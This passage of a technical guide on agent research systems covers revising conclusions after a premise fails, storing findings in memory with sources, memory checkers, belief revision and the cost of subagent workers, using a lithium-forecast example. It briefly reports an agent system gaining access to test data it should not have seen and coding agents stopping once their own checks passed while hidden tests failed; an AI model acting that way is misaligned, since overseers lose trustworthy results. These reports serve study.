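| Harrow supplies nothing next year | Change to 6,000 tonnes | Change to 50,000 tonnes |
| Supply will fall 40,000 tonnes short | Change to 34,000 tonnes short | Change to a surplus of 10,000 tonnes |
| Lithium prices will rise | Recheck the size of the rise | Reconsider entirely |
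| Batteries will cost more to make | Recheck if the price forecast changes | Reconsider entirely |
| The client should buy lithium early | Recheck | Reconsider entirely |
| A typical car battery needs a certain amount of lithium | Keep | Keep |

Each conclusion from the second row to the sixth rests at least partly on the one before it, so the order matters. The model can mark Harrow's output as invalidated and everything that depends on it as pending, then recheck the pending conclusions from the top down. If the new shortfall leaves the price forecast unchanged, the model can stop there and restore the remaining conclusions. This way, it avoids starting over completely, and also avoids correcting the sentence about Harrow while leaving the old shortfall in the summary.

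The model also has to check what it has already done with the old figure. If it sent the client a forecast of 40,000 tonnes last week, editing the draft still leaves the client with the wrong number. The model needs to prepare a correction, and ask a person if it lacks permission to send one.

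## Storing findings in memory

The lithium model has corrected its draft, but the reasons for the correction exist only in its context window. If nothing saves them, the model may read in its old notes next week that Harrow supplies nothing, and either repeat the mistake or redo the research.

Some findings don't need saving. If a worker looks up today's exchange rate so that the model can convert one price, no later step needs the number. Harrow's output, however, matters every time the model updates its forecast. A finding is worth keeping if later work will probably need it and a new search would take more work than storing it. Saving a finding is also risky, because later sessions tend to rely on the stored note without rechecking the source.

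### Where to keep it

| Place | How long it lasts | How the model recalls it | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Until the session ends or compaction removes it | Automatically | Add a correction, though the old text usually stays in view |
| External memory | Until something deletes it | The model or harness has to find it and load it | Edit or replace the record |
| Weights | Until further training changes them | Automatically, if training worked | Train again or edit the weights directly |

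*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main trade-off between storing information in external memory and in a model's weights. External memory can preserve information in its original form, but searching it takes time and may return irrelevant notes. Recall from the weights is fast, but adding information through further training is costly and risky. Researchers can also edit a single fact in the weights directly, but the edit includes no source or date for the model to check later. External memory is the best of these three options for research findings.

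### Writing a finding to memory

Saving the Harrow finding takes six steps:

1. **Extract the claim.** The worker's report contains two claims that could change separately: the mine is shut, and the plant will supply about 6,000 tonnes next year from leftover ore.
2. **Attach the source and date.** The record needs the date of publication as well as the date of the search, since a worker can read an old page today.
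3. **Compare it with what is stored.** The model searches its notes for other claims about Harrow's output.
4. **Resolve any conflict.** An old note gives the output as zero. The model marks that note as mistaken and keeps it, so a later session can see what changed.
5. **Save the record.** It includes links to the claims it rests on and the conclusions that use it.
6. **Recall it later.** A future session loads the claim with its date and status, and checks whether it is due for another look.

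The comparison is hard because a model may label the same thing "Harrow output" one week and "Harrow lithium production" the next. In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) fed a memory system a stream of facts about 239 attributes, and it created 346 entries. An update filed under a new label leaves the old value in place, so their system looks for existing labels with a similar meaning and asks a model whether any of them refers to the same thing as the new one.

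The full record for the 6,000 tonnes might be:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Harrow's plant will supply about 6,000 tonnes of lithium next year, from ore mined before the closure |
| Status | Current, with one source |
| Source | The owner's third-quarter report, with page number, web address and the relevant passage |
| Dates | Published 30 October, read by a worker on 5 December |
| Research | Link to the worker's brief and complete report |
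| Replaces | "Harrow supplies nothing next year" (mistaken) |
| Rests on | The mine stays shut, the pile of ore is as large as the owner reports, and the plant keeps running |
| Used by | The 34,000-tonne shortfall, which affects the price forecast, battery costs and the advice to buy early |
| Already sent | A forecast of a 40,000-tonne shortfall, sent to the client last week and not yet corrected |
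| Check again | When the owner publishes its next quarterly report |

The source, the dates and the "rests on" field record the claim's provenance. Together with the "used by" field, they let a later session find what else to change if the claim turns out to be wrong.

### How true facts become an unsupported memory

Even if the worker made no mistakes, the model can introduce one when it extracts the claim. Suppose the worker reports that Harrow's owner hopes to reopen the mine and that its plant is processing ore. The model might carelessly combine these two sourced facts into the false summary "Harrow is restarting production".

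*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from a collection of long conversations. The history describes Sharon Brown's hope of opening a sports academy and mentions separately that the people around her are supportive. The stored memory was that she is actively building the academy and that they support this effort.

Liu and Zhao examined 400 memories that language models had written from two such collections. They counted a memory as supported only if the earlier conversation backed every claim, relation and qualification in it. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, the job and the causal link. Two models labelled each memory independently, and a further review settled disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample.

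The passages the writing model cited did not adequately support 42.5% of the memories from one collection and 51.0% from the other. Liu and Zhao then searched the rest of the earlier conversation and added up to 12 passages per memory. The additions provided enough support for about 60% of the poorly supported memories, so most of those were sound but badly cited. Between 17% and 21% of all the memories remained unsupported.

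One remedy is to have a model check each memory before saving it. Liu and Zhao tested this on the 391 memories with clear labels (313 good and 78 bad). The checkers used only the cited passages, then the wider history, then the wider history with instructions to check each part of the memory. The table gives the percentage of memories that each checker admitted.

| Checker | Bad, citations | Bad, wider | Bad, wider and by part | Good, citations | Good, wider | Good, wider and by part |
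|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 84.6 | 80.8 | 76.9 | 90.4 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7 | 76.9 | 59.0 | 83.7 | 97.1 | 93.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 94.6 | 97.4 | 97.4 |

With the wider history, two of the three checkers kept more good memories but also admitted more bad ones. Without a check, 20% of the saved memories would be bad. The most selective setup, in which Gemma checked each part, would reduce this to about 14% but also discard 6% of the good memories.

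Checkers miss bad memories partly because the true facts in them are persuasive. In a controlled test, Liu and Zhao kept each memory the same and put the relevant evidence either in one place or across several passages. With the evidence spread out, Qwen caught only 8.6% of the bad memories when judging them as a whole and 11.4% when judging them part by part. Replacing the plausible passages with irrelevant ones cut the share of bad memories that checkers accepted from 65–88% to 0–10%. Checkers apparently find support for the pieces and overlook the missing link between them. Rejecting every memory that draws on several passages would also discard many good ones.

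More detailed checking causes the opposite error, the rejection of true memories. Liu and Zhao asked the checkers to confirm four additional true details alongside true memories. Qwen admitted almost as many as before, but Llama's admissions fell from 97.4% to 35.5% and Gemma's from 93.3% to 2.6%. Some loss is natural when a memory has to pass more checks. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true details, a memory with six details passes only 0.95⁶, or 74%, of the time. Such occasional errors can't explain a drop as large as Gemma's, so the longer list itself probably made it less confident.

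Memories can also change after they are saved. When models repeatedly rewrote and merged their notes, the time had changed in 70% of Gemma's notes and 91% of Qwen's by the fourth round. An event's status as planned, uncertain or actual changed even more often. Other conditions varied between rounds, so rewriting may not be the only cause. Still, the lithium model would be safer keeping the worker's original report and writing any new summary from that.

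### Checking a finding before recording it

A check can be more useful if a rejection leads to further research. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system built on this principle. A planning agent divides the question into smaller ones and records which answers depend on others. For example, to find out how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed, the system needs the date of signing, the president, his wife and her date of birth.

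A researcher agent proposes an answer to each smaller question and cites passages. A separate verifier then judges whether the passages support the answer and whether they distinguish it from plausible alternatives. It should reject Ronald Reagan as the president, since he was not in office on the date of signing. If the answer passes both tests, the system saves

S(v) = (x, E, σ)

where v is the question, x the answer, E the evidence and σ the status of the check. If it fails, the researcher gets an explanation and can try again, usually up to five times. In one case, the verifier rejected a film editor's surname because it could refer to someone else. The researcher then found the full name and credits from both films in the question.

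All the systems compared used the same open model, gpt-oss-120b. PANINI-DR correctly answered 73.3% of 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents. Removing the verifier and the checks on citations and evidence lowered accuracy by 16.0 points. Rejections often led to real changes, since 77 of the 101 submissions that passed after an earlier rejection had a new answer or new sources.

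This success is consistent with Liu and Zhao's results, because PANINI-DR's verifier has a precise question to check against and the researcher can look for missing evidence, whereas Liu and Zhao's checkers could only accept or reject. However, PANINI-DR uses about 7.3 times the estimated computation of the next-best system, SLEUTH, which scored 57.3%. Running SLEUTH eight times and taking its most common answer used slightly more computation than PANINI-DR and raised SLEUTH's score to 64.7%. Extra computation might therefore account for a little under half of the gap between the two systems.

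If an answer still fails its checks when the researcher runs out of attempts, PANINI-DR can save it anyway with a warning. Later agents can use that answer, but their usual summaries omit the warning, and results calculated from the answer don't carry it either. If Harrow's 6,000 tonnes were unconfirmed, the model should mark the 34,000-tonne shortfall as unconfirmed too.

### Replacing a value without losing the old one

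A search can also miss an update that was stored correctly. In an example from Qin and Lu, a runner tells an assistant that their best time for five kilometres is 27:12, and months later mentions beating it with 25:50. A search for the best time may return the earlier statement because it matches the question more closely. An assistant that overwrites the old time can't restore it if the new one turns out to be wrong.

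Qin and Lu's system, P-Mem, chooses the current value when an update arrives and keeps the value it replaces. A model classifies each update as one of six operations. One of these, no-op, changes no value and merely adds supporting evidence. The others would apply to the lithium notes as follows:

| Operation | Effect | Lithium example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The new value becomes current and the old one is marked as outdated | The mine reopens in June |
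| Reject | The new value becomes current and the old one is marked as wrong | The assumption of zero output was mistaken |
| Contest | Both values stay, with the conflict marked | The owner and the regulator report different tonnages |
| Resolve | One of the contested values becomes current | An audit settles the tonnage |
| Revoke | The system withdraws the current value and restores the one before it | The owner retracts its announcement that the mine has reopened |

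Qin and Lu tested P-Mem on 78 questions about facts that had changed during long chat histories. It gave the outdated answer 10.9% of the time, compared with 19.4% for MemoryOS, which retrieves relevant parts of the history. The improvement came from dropping any retrieved statement that a later one had replaced, and without that step P-Mem did worse than MemoryOS, at 23.6%.

Dropping statements lowered P-Mem's accuracy on these questions from 69.2% to 65.4%, because it sometimes removed text that was still needed. Accuracy fell further, from 29.3% to 15.2%, on questions that require adding things up, such as how many films someone has watched, because the system treated each new film as a replacement for the last. The lithium model would make the same mistake if it needed the sum of Harrow's first-quarter and second-quarter output but overwrote the first figure with the second.

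The benefits were much larger in controlled tests. After an object had moved eight times, P-Mem always gave its current location, while a model that had to work out the order from search results was right only 25% of the time. When a later message withdrew a mistaken update, P-Mem restored the previous value in every case where it had recorded the mistake, while a version that deleted old values could never restore them.

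These updates were unusually clear. In ordinary conversations, P-Mem gave outdated answers 33.3% of the time when it relied only on its saved values, because the small model that wrote them missed changes mentioned in passing. A larger model reduced the rate to 20.4%. Worker reports should be easier to store than conversation, especially if the brief requires explicit values and dates.

### Withdrawing what rested on a failed premise

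The conclusions built on Harrow's output need revising in memory as well as in the draft. Belief revision is the study of how to change a set of beliefs when new information arrives or a premise fails. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, trace their approach to the truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle described in 1979. That system stores the reasons for each conclusion, and when a reason fails, it follows the links and withdraws the conclusions that no longer have support. In 1985 Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out formal rules for revising beliefs while changing as little as possible. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version of Doyle's system kept several sets of assumptions side by side, much as the lithium model might keep one forecast with Harrow shut and another with it open.

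Withdrawing a belief is different from believing its opposite. If the only source for the Harrow mine's closure proves unreliable, that removes the model's reason to believe the mine is shut, but it doesn't show that the mine is open.

PACMI applies truth maintenance to notes in ordinary language. It stores memories as points in a graph, joined by "supports" and "used by" links. When new evidence arrives, a language model compares it with each possibly related memory and classifies the relation, for example as an update, a contradiction or unrelated. PACMI labels an updated memory "superseded" and follows the links from it. Anything the old memory supported becomes "needs verification", and anything that used those claims becomes "historical only". If several paths reach the same memory, the more restrictive label applies. PACMI deletes nothing, but it ranks outdated memories lower when a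 question concerns the present. It also warns the answering model when a question contains an outdated assumption.

In the lithium notes, "Harrow supplies nothing" would be marked as superseded, the 40,000-tonne shortfall as needing verification, and the advice to buy early as historical only. The last label seems too strong, since the smaller shortfall may still justify buying early.

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each. It answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the strongest alternative, and the whole difference came from questions with outdated assumptions. Removing the check for such assumptions lowered the score to 83%. When the system stopped following links to dependent memories, errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.057).

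The test is weak evidence for the part of PACMI most relevant here. Each case had only six old memories, so the answering model usually received the new evidence and the affected notes anyway. The researchers also supplied the links, which a running model would have to create itself. A system that had a model rewrite old memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, which is a good reason to keep superseded records.

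*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, addresses both gaps. It studies agents that remember whether pieces of software have passed a security check. In one example, a library depends on a model signed with a certain key, and the agent records that all three passed. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. When the user then asks to publish the library, an ordinary memory returns the library's old pass, which doesn't mention the key.

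Their system, Tether, records what each result depends on at the moment the agent saves it, while that information is still in view. A result remains valid only if

valid(v) = own(v) ∧ valid(every premise of v)

where own(v) means that nothing is wrong with v itself and ∧ means "and". Before the agent reads a stored pass, the software follows these links through the entire memory. If a premise has failed or a newer version of it exists, the pass reads as "not established". In simulated histories, agents with ordinary memory published 62% of the items that had become unsafe through something they depended on. With Tether, they published 0.3%, and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything.

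Tether relies on complete links. When the dependencies came up in a different session from the results, agents published 9.4–22.1% of the unsafe items. The lithium model should therefore fill in the "rests on" field when it saves the finding.

If nobody recorded a link between memories, the system has to infer it. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that lists many older memories a new observation might invalidate, then checks each against the original evidence. For example, a change of destination can invalidate a travel recommendation, but a later chat about trains doesn't. A system can also return to an earlier state. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) found that their research system had gained access to test data it should not have seen. Because the system had saved every step, they could identify the round responsible, restore an earlier checkpoint and rerun the affected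 research.

Tether's rule treats every premise as essential, but a research conclusion can sometimes hold without one of its premises. The model might expect lithium prices to rise both because of the shortfall and because a large producer is cutting output. If the shortfall disappears, the production cut may be reason enough. Language models often abandon a conclusion that still holds. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. They then withdrew the chosen candidate's priority. The models correctly changed their answer 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but correctly kept it only 46.7% of the time when the original candidate did.

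Writing out brief reasoning raised that figure to 74.5%. In five of the models, instructions to review the remaining evidence added 8.6 points on this task but only 3.2 on average across four tasks. A harness should therefore mark dependent conclusions for review and show the model the other reasons for them, rather than delete them automatically. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) adds that memory should keep a list of unfinished checks. Otherwise, a session that ends after correcting the shortfall could leave the price forecast unreviewed.

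### When a finding contradicts training

None of these corrections change the model's weights. If a worker reports next summer that the Harrow mine has reopened, every new session will still start with the outdated information that it is closed.

Earlier experiments got different results on whether a model will follow a document that contradicts what it believes. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models ignored such documents about 47% of the time in a 2021 experiment but followed them about 96% of the time in a 2024 experiment. The paper attributes the difference to how convincing the documents were. The 2021 researchers had swapped a name in an existing passage, so other details still pointed to the original answer, whereas the 2024 documents were fluent and consistent. Models also resist a contradicting document more if they have first seen one that supports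 their belief.

Recent frontier models still often follow a false document. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gave five models documents arguing for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that the models reliably answered correctly from memory. On most question sets, the models chose the document's answer more than half the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answer most often. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict, and those that did were much more likely to be right. Gemini and the two open models sometimes noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation shown to the user.

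Agents have a similar problem in longer research. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, found that agents tended to mention conflicting answers in the first tenth of a task. Several then did little to resolve the conflict, or gave a wrong final answer without admitting the remaining doubt. Telling agents to be more open about uncertainty often made them report it more, but also lowered their accuracy.

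Following the document was always a mistake in Luo and colleagues' test, because the researchers had made it false. For a running model, the right choice depends on which source is more reliable for that question. As before, let p_m be the chance that memory is right and p_w the chance that the worker is right. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the chance that the worker is right is

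p_w(1 − p_m) / [p_w(1 − p_m) + p_m(1 − p_w)]

With p_w = 0.9 and p_m = 0.6, this is 86%, so the model should accept the worker's report. If p_m is 0.99, it falls to 8%, and the report is probably wrong.

Whether a mine is open can change in a week, so p_m should be low and the model should accept a dated report from the owner over its own memory. The amount of lithium in a typical electric car battery is more stable, and the model has probably seen it in many sources. If a worker reports 80 kilograms, about ten times the real amount, the model should suspect a misplaced decimal point or a confusion with a lithium compound, and ask another worker to check. If the conflict remains, it should store both values as contested.

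It helps if the running model writes down the answer it expects when it starts the worker, before it sees the finding. In the protocol from *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), the model answers from memory with the document already in view, which the paper acknowledges is not a clean measure of what the model believed. If the finding differs from the expected answer, the model should note in the stored record that this contradicts its training and explain why it accepted the finding, for example because the mine reopened after training ended. Without that explanation, a later session might mistake the finding for an error and change it back.

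## When a worker is worth its cost

The lithium model could have searched for news of the Harrow mine itself. It has the same search tools as its worker and may well be the same model. The earlier rule for a single question compared using a worker with relying on memory. A developer deciding whether to use workers at all also has to compare them with one agent that does its own searching.

### Four possible causes of a gain

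A system with workers usually spends more tokens than a single agent. It can also search several places at once, give each question a clean context, and have one session check what another has written. Any of these could explain a better result, and a developer can supply each of them without workers:

| Possible cause | How to give it to a single agent |
|---|---|
| More tokens | Let it continue until it has spent as much as the team |
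| Parallel search | Let it send several searches in one step |
| Clean context | Clear its context now and then, and let it continue from its files |
| Independent checking | Tell it to check its work before it stops, or have a fresh session do so |

If the single agent catches up after one of these changes, that change probably explains the team's advantage.

Researchers can also compare the two systems at equal cost or at equal time. Suppose a single agent answers a question in 20 minutes for $2, and a team gives a slightly better answer in 8 minutes for $8. A client with a meeting in ten minutes would choose the team, because only the team would finish in time. A company with thousands of questions would want to know how well the single agent does when it can also spend $8 per question.

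A team of agents that uses more tokens than a single agent would probably do better, because accuracy tends to rise with token use. *Argus* (2026) reports that accuracy on BrowseComp, the benchmark of hard-to-find facts, rose with the logarithm of the tokens its searchers used, so each doubling added about the same number of points. A team that uses four times as many tokens as a single agent gets two such gains, and should score higher even if dividing the work has no other benefit.

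Workers can save tokens too. A model processes its whole context at every step, so if each of n steps adds s tokens, the total input is about

s·n(n − 1)/2

A single agent that reprocesses all its earlier steps at each new step processes 4.95 million tokens over 100 steps of 1,000 tokens. Five workers that take 20 steps each process a total of 0.95 million, plus the briefs and reports. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that splitting a task never increases this total if only one result passes between the parts. The proof assumes perfect knowledge of the task in advance. In practice, teams usually cost more than a single agent because workers repeat each other's searches and providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, which reduces the savings from splitting.

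### Anthropic's research system of 2025

The best documented early case is in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a blog post from June 2025. It is now history. The system used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have long since overtaken, and its lead agent had to wait for each group of workers to finish. It handled a query as follows:

1. The lead agent thought about how to approach the query and saved its plan to memory, because the system cut off any context beyond 200,000 tokens.
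2. It started workers, typically three to five at once, and gave each one part of the research.
3. Each worker searched, judged the results, chose its next search accordingly and eventually returned its findings.
4. The lead agent combined the findings, then either started more workers or decided that it had enough.
5. A separate citation agent went through the report and the documents to find a source for each claim.
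6. The user received the report with its citations.

Early versions started 50 workers for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and let agents distract each other with updates. Short briefs also led to mismatched and duplicated work. When the lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one worker investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Human testers noticed that the agents chose content farms over better sources, such as academic papers, that ranked lower in search results.

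Anthropic dealt with the excess by adding rules to the lead agent's instructions for how many agents and tool calls to use. Finding a simple fact called for one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might need two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research could use more than ten workers. Under these rules, the question about Harrow would get one agent, while a survey of every lithium mine in the world might get a dozen.

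With Opus 4 as lead agent and Sonnet 4 as workers, the system outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. This gain is relative, so the score could have risen from 20 to 38 or from 40 to 76. In one of Anthropic's examples, the task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The lead agent and its workers found the answers, while the single agent failed after a slow series of searches. This task suits workers especially well because each company is a separate lookup.

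The comparison did not control for token use. In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system used nearly four times as many as the single agent. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, and Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. This correlation does not show whether a single agent could have used the same tokens as effectively, though Anthropic argues that a single agent reaches its limits first. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

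The case for using workers was stronger on speed, because running them in parallel and letting each use several tools at once cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%.

Later models gain only a few points from workers on BrowseComp, as the leaderboards suggested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 83.7% for the best single agent and 86.6% for a multi-agent version.

### Parallel workers in coding

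Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, measured the benefit more carefully in November 2026, using OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Their agents built whole programs, either alone or with permission to start up to 20 workers. The researchers drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo the agent gets only a written specification. In ProgramBench it can also run a finished copy of the program. The scores are percentages of hidden tests passed:

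| Benchmark and model | Alone | With workers | Cost with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 | 70.6 | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 | 77.4 | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 | 71.0 | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 84.2 | 2.6 times |

Workers therefore added about 1 to 5 points, but the single agent did as well or better at equal cost. The gains are uncertain because two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, and a single task accounts for 2.5 of the 4.7 points in the last row. On both benchmarks, Sol did worse with workers using the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna than it did alone. The Cohere team study found larger gains, but its single agents stopped after two or three minutes, while the single agents here worked for 18 to 61 minutes on average.

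On ProgramBench the gain came mostly from hard tasks, so Lyu and colleagues looked at 16 of those in detail. All 17 of the single-agent runs they read, by GPT-5.6 Sol, ended right after one of the agent's own checks passed, although many hidden tests still failed. For a database tool, the agent's checks never connected to a database.

They then added one sentence to the single agent's instructions. It told the agent to try every part of the finished program before writing any code, and to check each behaviour it had recorded before stopping. The table gives the average change from the plain single agent:

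| Model | Points from workers | Added cost | Points from the sentence | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +8.8 | 275% | +6.7 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | +6.0 | 291% | +0.8 | 5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +2.8 | 176% | −1.5 | −9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence recovered about three quarters of the average gain for less than a fifth of the added cost. Much of this came from a few tasks. On atlas, a database schema tool, the agent scored 47% alone, 75% with the sentence and 77% with workers. The median task gained only 1.3 points from the sentence, compared with 4.9 from workers.

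The newest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had less to gain from workers on these tasks. It worked for 67 minutes before stopping, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored much higher alone. Lyu and colleagues conclude that workers become less useful as single agents learn to check their own work. That is plausible, but the trend depends on which tasks are chosen. On the ten hard tasks in the random sample, the median gain from workers rose from 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

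Clearing the agent's context also helped. In this experiment, a single agent had already worked on each program for 8 to 12 hours. It then either continued in the same conversation or had its context cleared every three hours and carried on from the existing code. The fresh sessions made faster progress in the first hour in all six comparisons, but ended clearly ahead in only one. In that case, the agent in the old conversation spent its first hour on the one unfinished item in its notes, and six hours later the program still passed the same tests as before. At equal cost, a new team of agents starting from the same code did no better than the fresh single sessions.

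Some of this should carry over to research. A research agent can also stop at the first piece of confirming evidence, such as a press release announcing that Harrow will reopen, and a long conversation can keep any agent on an unproductive line of inquiry. The instruction to check is harder to carry over, because a research agent has no finished reference to test its answers against. Even in coding, checking seems to require a reliable reference. Telling the agent to check every example in the specification lowered its score on each of four hard NL2Repo tasks.

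Splitting up coding also creates the work of fitting the pieces together, which research often avoids. In one test, workers wrote the nine standard libraries of a programming language while the lead agent wrote the core. Two of the libraries needed a connection to the core that no agent had built, and this accounted for most of the tests on which the team did worse than the single agent. Findings about two separate mines need much less fitting together, although someone still has to notice if one report counts lithium metal and the other a lithium compound.

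### Research on an equal budget

Yuan and colleagues tested coding and research in the same harness, Codex, with the same two models. Their worker system made little difference when agents built software from a specification, and it did slightly worse than a single agent on command-line tasks. But it helped on Deep Research Bench II, which grades reports against points taken from expert reports. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 51.5 to 55.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 52.8 to 55.7.

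This was close to an equal-cost comparison. With DeepSeek, the team processed 2% less input than the single agent and wrote nearly three times as much output, but output was under 1% of all tokens. If prices were in the same proportion as GPT-5.6 Sol's, the team would cost between 0% and 19% more than the single agent, depending on how much of the input qualified for the lower price. Having workers was not enough by itself, since three rival team designs used more input with DeepSeek and scored between 48.4 and 54.4.

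The researchers attribute the difference between coding and research to how the steps of a task depend on each other. A step suits a worker if the rest of the task needs only a single result from it. The Harrow question qualifies because the forecast needs only the tonnage and its date. Work on shared code usually has many dependencies, too many for a short report to cover.

Adding workers improved the reports only up to a point. With DeepSeek, a limit of two agents, including the main one, gave no gain. A limit of four scored best, and a limit of six scored 1.5 points lower while processing more than twice as much input. In machine-learning research, *AIRA_2* (2026) found that the best number of workers grew with the square root of the computing budget, so four times the budget doubled the best number. Those workers try out independent solutions, and the paper limits the claim to its own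 design.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared runs with and without workers on BrowseComp under the same budget. With workers, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 72.3% for Qwen3.8-Max, from 67.4% to 75.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 65.2% to 71.2% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Workers lowered the smaller Ling-3-Flash's accuracy by a point, but raised it by 7 points after the model was trained to delegate, which is consistent with SearchSwarm's gains from training. The paper reports token use only for the runs with workers, so the single agents may have used less than their full budget.

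Even the trained model requested many reports of doubtful value. A judging model rated 32% of them helpful and 10% harmful, and found no clear effect from the rest.

Systems with equal limits can still use very different amounts of compute. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) matched the maximum number of iterations. On a fixed-document version of BrowseComp, agents that worked without coordination did 35% worse than a single agent, while coordinated teams did modestly better. But *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports that the single agent in that study took 7.2 turns on average, while the centrally coordinated team took 27.7. Comparisons that don't match compute at all can show a much wider performance gap. In *InfoSeeker* (2026), a hierarchy of workers completed 12.5% of a set of broad search tasks, compared with 6.0% for a single agent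 with the same tools.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make the best theoretical case against workers. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in a single agent's context and M a message written from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. In their tests, all systems had the same allowance of reasoning tokens, and a single agent generally matched or beat five team designs. With 500 tokens it averaged 39.0% and the best team design 38.0%.

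The agents in these tests did not search the web. A worker that reads about Harrow writes its message from pages the running model hasn't seen, so the inequality is a reason not to use the worker only if a single agent would read the same pages and make full use of them. Tran and Kiela predict that teams can do better than a single agent when a long or cluttered context makes it miss things, and two hundred pages about a mine could easily do that.

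Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, separated the effect of clean context from that of dividing up a task. They gave agents the same sequence of subtasks and the same maximum number of steps, either in one shared context or in separate contexts joined by short messages. In their theory, the gain from separate contexts is

G = H(M | m) − βΔ(m)

Here M is the full context of an earlier worker, and m is the message it passes on. H(M | m) is the information the message leaves out, and Δ(m) is the part of that information that later work needed. β is larger for stronger models, which make better use of a full context. Leaving information out therefore helps until something important is lost, and that loss hurts stronger models more.

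The results broadly agree, although the researchers judged rather than measured how much each task's messages needed to carry. On WideSearch, which consists of many mostly independent searches, separate contexts raised the score by 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the weakest model and by 0.028 with the strongest. On travel plans with strict overall requirements, separate contexts lowered the strongest model's score by 0.233. Research for one table of mine outputs resembles WideSearch. Writing the forecast resembles the travel plan, so it should probably stay with the running model.

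A model can search in parallel without workers. *CHART* (2026) trained two versions of one small model, each allowed about 25 searches per question. The version that sent about four searches at a time was 4 points more accurate than the one that sent them singly. The sequential version took 4.4 times as many turns, and it processed 2.5 times as much input because it reprocessed its growing context after every search. A developer who wants workers only for speed should first try having the model send its own searches in parallel.

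Independent checking is the cause with the least evidence. PANINI-DR was much less accurate without its verifier, but none of these studies used research questions to compare a separate checker with a single agent told to check its own work at the same cost.

### When to use one loop

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advises companies to fold many of their subagents into the main agent's loop. The advice is aimed at designs in which one agent classifies a request, another plans, and a specialist for each product or department takes over. According to the article, such systems often end up copying the company's organisation chart. One company used a dozen specialist agents for customer service, which made replies slower and their tone inconsistent.

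Anthropic found that a single agent with "skills", which are instructions it loads only when it needs them, frequently gave better results in several companies' systems, often at lower cost and with less delay. It still recommends subagents in three situations:

- A single agent's performance measurably declines because its context is too full.
- Several tasks can run in parallel in fresh contexts that the system can discard afterwards.
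- A single agent has trouble choosing among its tools, or its instructions conflict.

This advice comes from a vendor, is about business software, and mostly concerns permanent specialists. A worker that reads two hundred pages about Harrow and is then discarded fits the description of a fresh, disposable context. Anthropic still lists its own research system among the good uses.

A rough calculation shows when keeping those pages out of the running model's context pays for itself. Suppose they come to 60,000 tokens and the worker's report to 1,500. Lyu and colleagues list GPT-5.6 Sol's price for text it has recently processed as $0.40 per million tokens. If the running model reads the pages itself, keeping them in context costs 2.4 cents at every later step, compared with 0.06 cents for the report. If using a worker costs 30 cents more than searching directly, because of its own instructions,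 brief and report, the running model recovers the difference after

0.30 / (0.024 − 0.0006) ≈ 13 steps

This ignores compaction, which would remove the pages sooner, and any effect on the quality of the answer. A task that runs for weeks easily passes 13 steps. If the question comes up in the last few steps, or a quick search would add only 2,000 tokens, the lithium model should look up the answer itself.

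## How mistaken findings arise and spread

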